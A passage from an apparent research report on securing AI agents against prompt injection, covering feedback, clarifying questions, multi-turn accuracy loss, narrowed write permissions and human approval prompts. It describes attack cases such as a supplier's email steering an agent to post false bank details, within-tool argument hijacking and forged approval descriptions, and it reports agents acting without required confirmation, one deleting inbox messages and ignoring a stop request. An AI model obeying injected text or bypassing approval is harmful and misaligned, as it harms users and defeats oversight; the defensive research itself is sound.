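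How much of the result the agent sees also matters. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) varied this for agents that operate chip-design software. The full system succeeded on 76.5% of first attempts, against 68.6% when it could not execute anything. Agents that learned only whether a command had passed or failed did worse than agents that saw the full state, and cost more to run because they had to guess why a command had failed. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), where models planned the actions of machines with several components, the version that only notified the model of an error had the second-lowest success rate of those tested.

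This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect an agent by reducing each tool result to a yes or no. But the feedback in these experiments came from compilers, simulators and tests, which the supplier cannot write to. To retry a failed post, the agent needs the chat service's error message, not the supplier's emails. A developer may therefore be able to keep much of this benefit while restricting what outsiders' text can do. The size of the gains is harder to carry over to office work, because an inbox search doesn't check an agent's summary the way Lean checks a proof.

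### The value of clarifying questions

The most detailed evidence on questions also comes from programming. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a vague summary without the details needed for a fix. They compared three settings:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original issue and cannot ask anything.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary and cannot ask anything.
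- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user before solving the problem.

GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing. If asked for anything else, it was supposed to say that it didn't know. All six models solved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one.

The paper reports improvements of "up to 74%" over the non-interactive setting. This must be the relative gain for the model that benefited most, since no model solved 74% of the issues after asking questions. Going from 23 solved issues in a hundred to 40, for example, is a gain of about 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The paper gives conflicting absolute success rates for Sonnet 4, so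 the 89% figure deserves some caution.

Agents rarely asked unless their instructions pushed them to. In a separate test, each model received either a complete or a vague issue and could choose whether to ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. When the instruction stressed that success depended on asking, Sonnet 4 asked none on 18% of the vague issues and asked unnecessarily on 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer can't assume that an agent will ask the user questions just because it can.

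Good questions also depended on earlier tool calls. The Claude Sonnet models first explored the code and then asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen roughly six, but they obtained similar amounts of information. The agent in the supplier task also reads the thread before it asks about the date. With this order, untrusted text is already in the context when the agent writes its question.

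Real users would probably help less than this simulated one, because they forget details, answer vaguely or don't reply. The summaries also left out more than most vague issues, which often still include an error message or a piece of code, so questions had more to recover. Still, some information, such as the delivery date, exists only in the user's head. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not resolve that kind of ambiguity by itself.

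### Do models get worse over many turns?

There is good evidence that models do worse when a task reaches them over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could solve from one complete message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so splitting the tasks had lost little information.

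The researchers ran each task ten times per model to separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Models could still do the task in a good run, but they did it badly much more often. They tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick to that answer when later messages contradicted it.

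Those models are now old, but the effect persists in models of 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the tasks with eight models. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% over several turns. The average includes some small, older models, but four recent ones show the same drop on tool calls and almost none on code:

| Model | Code, one message | Code, several turns | Tool calls, one message | Tool calls, several turns |
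|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 93.0% | 86.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0% | 88.0% | 95.2% | 51.0% |

The tool-call column is the closest to an agent that posts messages, and the losses there look alarming. The scoring may exaggerate them because it counts only the last reply, so an agent that made two of three required calls earlier and the third at the end would presumably fail. But *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also found comparatively large losses on tool calls and database queries, with all five of its models doing worse.

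Some of Chen and colleagues' other conditions resemble ordinary office conversations. In one, the user suggests a change and then rejects it, such as "Could we do the 21st? No, keep the 14th." This lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points, and almost 60% of the new errors contained the rejected content. In the supplier example, the agent might post the 21st. Adding two messages that only went over a settled requirement lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points.

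The losses are not always so large. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched between related tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%. Switching tasks caused most of the loss in mathematics. GPT-5.5 still scored 96.0% there when users only revealed details gradually. In web research, however, gradual disclosure alone lowered the score from 65% to 46%.

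Chen and colleagues found much larger drops than Tack and colleagues, which probably has to do with how finely each group divided its tasks. Tack and colleagues' test of gradual disclosure had three turns, whereas Chen and colleagues followed the 2025 method of revealing one piece at a time until none remained. These studies share tasks or authors, so they are not fully independent. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, though later questions may be harder.

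These findings don't contradict the case for clarifying questions. The multi-turn studies show that models do worse when they receive information late than when they have all of it at the start, but they don't compare asking with guessing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that every model did better after asking questions than with only the vague summary, though worse than with the complete issue. An agent should therefore ask when it lacks something it cannot look up, preferably early and in one message.

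Restating the request recovers part of the loss. In the 2025 study, a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% for a single complete message. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an accurate restatement at every turn of a database task with switches, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with one message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studied models that answer from retrieved documents, found that consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely for some retrieval methods, though at least one of the models it tested had hardly any gap to begin with.

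Developers can also train models for this. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models to maintain a short running memory in place of the growing conversation. This substantially reduced the loss, and the benefit carried over to harder mathematics and questions about long documents. An agent doesn't need write access to any other application to keep such a memory or to restate the agreed date before it composes the post.

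## How far can write access be narrowed before the agent stops being useful?

A developer can limit an agent's writes by restricting which tools it has, where it can send things and how often. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions in the connected services instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. An instruction never to email outsiders doesn't meet that standard, because it works only if the model follows it.

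| Level of access | Who enforces it | The supplier task | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The mail and chat services | The user copies the date into the channel | Mislead the user, or leak data through searches and links |
| Drafts | The services, if they separate drafting from sending | The agent prepares the post and the user sends it | The same, and plant false details that the user overlooks |
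| Fixed recipients or folders | The chat service or the tool's own code | The agent posts, but only in the team's channel | Put false or malicious text in that channel |
| Permissions for one task | Software that checks each call | The agent posts once, in the channel the user named | Influence the text of that post |
| Full access | Only the normal limits on the user's account | The agent posts, and could also send mail or delete messages | Everything in the threat model |

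### Read-only access

With read-only access in the supplier example, the user has to copy and paste once, but the agent cannot post under the user's name, forward rivals' quotes by email or delete the message that carried the injection.

Many agents connect to services through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without receiving the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the user approves one or more scopes, each a fixed permission for a type of operation such as listing contacts. The service can then refuse any operation outside those scopes.

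Developers can easily request more access than they need. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Google lists the scopes that authorise each method of 517 programming interfaces. When a method has several scopes, any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses which to request. An agent that only summarises mail may therefore hold a broader permission than it needs. Microsoft publishes a similar catalogue and gives almost every permission a privilege level, which should make excessive requests easier to spot.

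OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a connection that was read-only when a company approved it. It advises companies to keep new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

### Drafts and two-step writes

If the agent can save drafts, the user no longer has to copy anything. The agent prepares the message for the team's channel, and the user reads it and presses send. The chat service can enforce this if it has separate permissions for drafting and sending. If one permission covers both, only the developer's software prevents the agent from sending.

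A draft is the simplest form of a two-step write, in which one call prepares an action and a separate call carries it out only if it passes a check. The checker can be the user, a fixed rule or another model. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private project and is allowed to open a draft pull request but not merge it. Suppose a file in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may well propose those changes, but the project's rules should block them before they reach the product.

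Checking at the second step can use information that isn't available when a tool is vetted in advance. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. A written description tells the model how to compose that text. An honest description has it use a fixed template, while a malicious one has it copy a password from the context. The code is identical, so someone who reviews only the code cannot tell which version is safe. Just before the email is sent, a checker can compare the actual text with the user's request and with what the agent has read.

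The checker also has to check exactly what will be sent. PACE first takes a fixed copy of the arguments and bases its decision on that copy. Without a precaution like this, an agent could get one draft approved and then edit it before sending.

A two-step write controls only the action it is attached to. OpenAI discusses an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can stop a bad reply from going out, but by then the agent has already read sensitive records and can still disclose them by another permitted route.

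A draft can expose private data if other people can see it, as they could see the pull request in the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

The check also catches only errors the checker can recognise. A user will probably notice a stranger's address in the recipient field, but may not remember whether the supplier's bank account ends in 41 or 47.

### Fixed recipients and folders

An agent with fixed recipients can write without asking, but only to destinations on a preset list, often called an allowlist. For the supplier task, the developer could provide a posting tool with the team's channel built in and no field for any other destination. The model then can't choose another recipient, whatever it reads. For files, the developer could restrict writing to a single folder.

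This stops the agent from using the tool to send competitors' quotes to the supplier, but the supplier's text can still influence what the agent posts to the team.

The banking tasks in AgentDojo give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of restricting recipients. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts a written policy into fixed rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. Seven of the nine banking attack goals depend on whether the user named the target of the write.

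Yu and colleagues tested an agent running Gemma 4 26B, a model that a company can run on its own computers. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without protection, and in none of 288 attempts with the rules. But in eight of those attempts, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the account's history. The rules allow this, and AgentDojo doesn't count it as a success because the money didn't reach the attacker.

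The rules also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the rules and 79.2% without them, although with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. The rules block the payment because the user did not name the account and has never paid it before. An agent in a real finance department would have the same problem with every new supplier.

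### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

Permission to use a tool usually covers any arguments the model supplies. *Beyond OAuth* attributes this to the design of scopes, which specify a type of operation but not the details of the user's task. For example, an agent that needs permission to email Alice gets permission to email anyone. If it emails an attacker instead, the mail service treats the message as another use of the same permission.

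*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the intended tool but change a sensitive argument. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and text from another source gives a different account number. The agent calls the right tool with the right amount, so checking the tool's name doesn't reveal the attack.

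ToolFence limits the arguments as well as the tools:

1. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a separate model instance receives the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools. It writes a list of permitted calls.
2. Each entry names a tool, usually sets a maximum number of uses and states where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be the user's request or a particular field in the result of a particular tool. The agent can choose other arguments freely.
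3. Before each call, ordinary code checks the tool, the values, the stage of the task and the number of uses left.
4. If the agent proposes a call that is not on the list, another model instance decides whether the user's request requires it. If so, the software adds a permission for that call.

In simplified notation, the permission for one payment to a company called BillPay is:

(tool = send_money, recipient = BillPay, amount = 100, uses = 1)

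A payment to anyone else fails the check, and so does a second payment to BillPay.

For the supplier task, the entry would allow one use of the posting tool, in the team's channel. The user chooses the date only in step 4, so the software would also have to accept that answer as a trusted instruction. The wording of the post is harder to fix in advance. If the agent can choose the wording freely, the supplier can still influence it.

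Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with an undefended agent and with AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits which tools the agent can use but doesn't check their arguments. The attack figures are averages over six wordings of the injection.

| Model | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
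| Qwen3-max | Tool filter | 48.3% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-max | ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tool filter | 42.3% | 40.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ToolFence | 57.5% | 55.2% | 0.0% |

The tool filter stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The filter was noticeably weaker against within-tool hijacking than against attacks that needed an extra tool. ToolFence reduced utility by only about two percentage points, but in a timed sample it increased average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

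ToolFence's score of zero on AgentDojo is not exceptional, since two other defences in the same comparison also scored zero against these fixed attacks. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which an attacking program refines the injected text and spreads it over several records. Attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. An attacker who spreads instructions out can make a malicious action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

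Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it with Llama on the ASB benchmark. Without the checks on arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and utility under attack hardly changed. Without the option of adding permissions during a task, the attack success rate was about as low as with the full system, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. Most of the protection therefore came from the checks on arguments, while the agent's usefulness depended on being able to add permissions that the initial list had left out.

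In a further test with 285 unauthorised calls, checking only the tool stopped 31 of them, and the full set of checks stopped 280. The researchers had constructed many of these calls to break the rules on stages and uses, so the proportions would differ in practice. The five calls that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A check on where a value came from cannot catch this, because the value did come from the user.

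### Permissions issued for one task

ToolFence starts with a new list for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also sets permissions for each task but focuses on how they may change while the agent works. In its example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. A model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can limit posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

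Progent treats additions and restrictions differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may remove permissions, but if it allows any call that the old policy did not, it needs approval from the user or from a rule set up beforehand. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies. Injected text may mislead the model that proposes the policy, but it cannot make the solver treat an added permission as a restriction.

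Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. The initial policy alone, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted content, reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

In the main test, however, the researchers had the system accept every proposed addition, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote its policies, without the protection a careful approver would add. That result is encouraging for the policies, but the test did not measure how well people would tell a necessary addition from a malicious one.

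Yu and colleagues, whose own system competes with Progent, reran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and utility without attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks involved requests to pay a bill "like last month" or to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request contains the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request could not restrict the payment to the correct account, and the attacker's number was accepted.

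The supplier task is easier to protect in this respect because the user names the channel. But in Progent's Slack example, the policy fixes the recipient and does not restrict the message text. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Putting false bank details in a permitted post would be such an attack.

MiniScope applies the same idea to the permissions that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, it works out which OAuth scopes a plan needs, selects the set that scores lowest on a model of risk or burden, and asks the user to approve it. Services can enforce this selection without new software. However, it can be no narrower than the scopes themselves, so even a minimal permission to send email covers every recipient.

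*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations from parts of the user's request. In the paper's own tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that it can be unclear how to divide a request into such parts, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. It also recommends limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model. In the supplier task, the software could return only the supplier's thread, so the agent would have no rival quotes to leak. Many tasks allow this sort of limit, and it doesn't make the agent less useful when the agent doesn't need the rest of the inbox.

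### Full access and the Rule of Two

With full access, an agent can handle requests whose steps nobody could list in advance, but the supplier can also do anything the user's account can. To still reduce the damage, OWASP suggests limiting how many emails the agent can send in a given time and making sure it acts with one user's rights instead of through an account that can open everyone's files. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly. It also notes that if controls make legitimate work difficult, users may turn to tools with less supervision, so the strictest setting is not always the safest.

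Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test for deciding when an agent has too much access. It considers three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three within a session (a single context). If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as human approval.

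Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect private messages and forward them to an attacker. Each permitted pair prevents this in a different way:

- **B and C:** Email-Bot processes only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model.
- **A and C:** it has no access to sensitive data or systems. It might, for instance, run in a test environment.
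- **A and B:** it can send emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

All three options make Email-Bot less useful. With B and C, it could not read the supplier's emails unless the user counted him as trustworthy. A commentary on a security blog, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of how the software would tell untrusted emails from the rest of the inbox. With A and C, Email-Bot could not manage a real inbox, because the inbox is private data. The combination of A and B preserves the most usefulness and amounts to the drafts and fixed recipients described above.

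An agent may also change pairs during a session if this breaks the path from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to internal systems. The software then makes a one-way switch, turning off the agent's ability to communicate and giving it access to those systems. The agent cannot safely regain that ability in the same session, because the web pages are still in its context and it has now seen private data.

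In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because, unlike his lethal trifecta, it covers state changes as well as data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent with both can do harm even without private data, for instance by announcing the false bank details. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

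Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, and Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Under this definition, an agent without B can write freely, but only to systems that don't matter for its user's security. That answers the objection, but it leaves few office uses for an agent with only A and C. Even a team's chat channel probably counts as a sensitive system, because colleagues act on what they read there. Meta's own example is a research assistant that fills in forms on public websites from a browser with no saved logins.

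The supplier task involves all three properties: the agent reads the supplier's emails, has access to the user's inbox and posts to colleagues. If Meta's treatment of Email-Bot applies here, limiting the tool to team posts might satisfy the rule, because the recipients are trusted. The agent could then pass on the false bank details without breaking the rule. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it does not cover every consequence of an injection. On a stricter reading, any post changes state, and the agent would need the user's approval before step 5.

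## Does asking the user before each write work?

Software has to hold the post until the user answers if approval is required before step 5. Telling the model to ask is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

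### How a confirmation works

In ChatGPT, a confirmation proceeds roughly like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call, and ChatGPT works out whether the tool can write. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it looks for readOnlyHint, the Model Context Protocol's read-only mark, and treats any tool without that mark as a write.
2. ChatGPT compares the call with the permission level for that app or account. It then runs the call, asks the user or refuses.
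3. If it asks, the user sees a card with the app and the proposed action. In developer mode, the user can also open the call and read the complete input that the tool will receive.
4. The user declines, allows the action once, or chooses an answer that also covers later actions.

OpenAI lists four permission levels, although not every account or app offers all of them. They would apply to the supplier task as follows.

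| Level | Opening the supplier's emails | Posting in the team's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | May ask or refuse, since sending a message can count as higher-risk |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs |

A tool's developer decides whether to add readOnlyHint. Adding it to a tool that can write removes the prompt that would have warned the user, while omitting it from a read-only tool only causes unnecessary prompts. Companies have some protection against later changes. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" copy of the tool list that an administrator approved, and a developer's changes take effect only after an administrator has reviewed them. This does not help if the approved copy already marked a tool incorrectly.

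How long an answer to ChatGPT's permission prompt lasts depends on the option the user picks. "Allow once" covers a single action. "Allow low-risk actions" also covers future low-risk actions through the same connected account. "Always allow" covers future actions without further prompts, but ChatGPT doesn't offer it as a lasting permission to members of company-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. In developer mode, the user can have ChatGPT remember an approval or refusal of one tool for the rest of the conversation, but the prompts return if the user starts a new conversation or refreshes the page.

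A remembered approval applies to the tool, whatever arguments the agent passes to it. Suppose the user approves the post about the delivery date and lets ChatGPT remember the choice. If the supplier's text later leads the agent to post false bank details, ChatGPT won't ask for approval. OpenAI advises remembering an approval only for an application the user trusts to make further writes. Here the chat application is trustworthy, but the danger comes from an email.

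For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Anthropic's Claude. Claude had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model was sometimes approving actions in the user's place, and that the only way to prevent this was to revoke access to the tool.

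ChatGPT's ordinary chat was stricter at the time. It asked about every action covered by a permission setting and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. A user who had restricted the Gmail connection could therefore still have left the same inbox open to agent mode. These products change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on all but the enterprise plans, most Claude apps would soon start new sessions with an automated check instead of individual prompts.

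### What the user can check

Asking the user to confirm each write works best against actions that look out of place. For example, an attentive user who had asked only for a post in the team's channel would refuse to send an email giving a supplier its competitors' quotes.

Altered wording in a post that the user did request is harder to spot. The user must compare the post with the emails, and they may have asked for a summary to avoid reading those. A post can also contain invisible characters, which the person approving it can't see but a colleague's agent would read. Software can strip these characters before it displays and sends the text, as GitHub's server now does with incoming issues.

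The approval prompt may also describe the action wrongly. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that coding agents often write the description that the user approves, so an injected instruction can change both the action and its description. An attacker might have the agent call a harmful command a routine test, push the harmful part out of view with filler text, or encode it so that the user can't read it. The attacker might also swap in a different action after the user has approved the first.

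Weng proposes that separate software, rather than the agent, describe each call to the user. The software builds the prompt from the actual call and ties the approval to that exact call, so any other call needs a new approval. Banks and hardware wallets already protect payments similarly, by showing the transaction on a display that other software cannot alter. But computer commands are hard to translate into plain language, and Weng's prototype flagged most ordinary ones as impossible to inspect, so it would produce a great many prompts. The method should suit the supplier task better, since a chat post consists of a channel name and a message that anyone can read.

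Uninformative prompts contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the consequences clear (some reports evidently fall into both groups). The study notes that a prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because a user who refuses a harmful action has no damage to report.

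### How carefully people read the prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve frequent prompts without reading them. Wang and colleagues consider it the main weakness in how companies now secure agents. They reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users set the agent's scope, and 14 let them write rules. Asking before each sensitive action gave strong protection in principle but demanded the most effort from the user. People become "OK-button machines", in the paper's words, because a single request to reorganise some login code can produce dozens of prompts.

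Wang and colleagues also describe how users who tire of the prompts click "always allow", which removes the prompt and widens the agent's permissions, often permanently. Only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow permissions again. Michael and Roesner likewise found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it.

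The largest published set of figures comes from Anthropic, which found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence about whether asking works, since most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive user would approve them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

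To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers believed they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

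Anthropic used this study to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be in their own work. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but testers who went through more than 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even the early figure is low, since about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to tire of the prompts.

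Software professionals give a more flattering account of themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
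- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. Among respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. If that is true, prompts for harmless reads use up attention that people would rather give to writes. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and the supplier task requires that access from the start.

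Security researchers knew about this fatigue long before agents existed. Wang and colleagues recall that most people ignored early browser warnings about a website's security certificate. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the language, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic. This is only a rough guide to agents, though, because an agent's user may see dozens of warnings in an afternoon, while a browser user sees one occasionally.

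### Approving an action, a plan or a category

Yan tested the alternatives on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. No attacker was involved, but as with an injection, the user had to notice an action nobody had asked for.

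One group approved or refused every action. The second was asked only about the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Total time |
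|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Approve what a model flags | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Rules for categories | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

Category rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although "never" would have blocked all of that overreach without stopping any necessary action. Seventeen of the 35 later approved at least one action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

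Yan cautions that the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more, because the groups differed in several ways at once. The difference between category rules and model flagging was also not statistically significant after correction. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of safety.

When people in Yan's study had to approve every action, they stopped about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount, while Anthropic's testers had to judge a command. Yan's participants also saw seven suspicious actions among 18, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. An email or chat post is as easy to read as Yan's prompts, but a real injection would be at least as rare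 as Anthropic's planted command. The catch rate for the supplier task is therefore probably somewhere between the two.

Yan's results for individual actions also suggest how an attacker might get past an attentive user. Of those who had to approve everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. People tend to accept unrequested help if it looks harmless, so a supplier who wants a link in the team's channel would probably have a better chance of approval by calling it the delivery tracking page.

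Users seem to pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but a person has to read a plan to reject it on any grounds. Unlike a prompt for a single step, a plan also shows how the steps fit together.

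The timing of the user's approval matters a good deal. If the agent in the supplier example proposes its plan before it opens the emails, the supplier cannot have influenced the plan, but the user approves the post without seeing its text. If the agent writes the plan after reading them, the plan can include the text, but the supplier may have influenced both the steps and the reasons the agent gives for them.

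Some products leave the user's check until the end of a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared this with checks at chosen points along the way. Of 48 participants who tried both, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also shortened the tasks by 13.5%. Those checks were meant to stop a mistake from spreading to later steps, not to catch an attacker. Writes add another reason not to wait until the end, because colleagues may already have read a message by then unless the software has held it back.

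### Should a person decide at all?

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human approval because only the user knows what they meant, and even a better model couldn't supply a preference that the user never expressed. They add that a model checking another model may be vulnerable to the same injection, whereas a person who limits the agent to one folder has set a rule that software can enforce exactly. They also see the independent choice of human approval by so many companies as evidence that it works.

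Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That soon became outdated, as Anthropic was making an automated check the default within months. Companies may ask for approval because a prompt is easy to build and leaves the decision with the customer, whether or not it prevents much harm.

The argument about intent is stronger, but it shows only that the user has the necessary information. A prompt works only if the user also reads it and connects it with what they wanted. Anthropic's testers surely did not want to run a dangerous command, but most approved it anyway. Frequent prompts make this worse because people learn that the right answer is nearly always yes.

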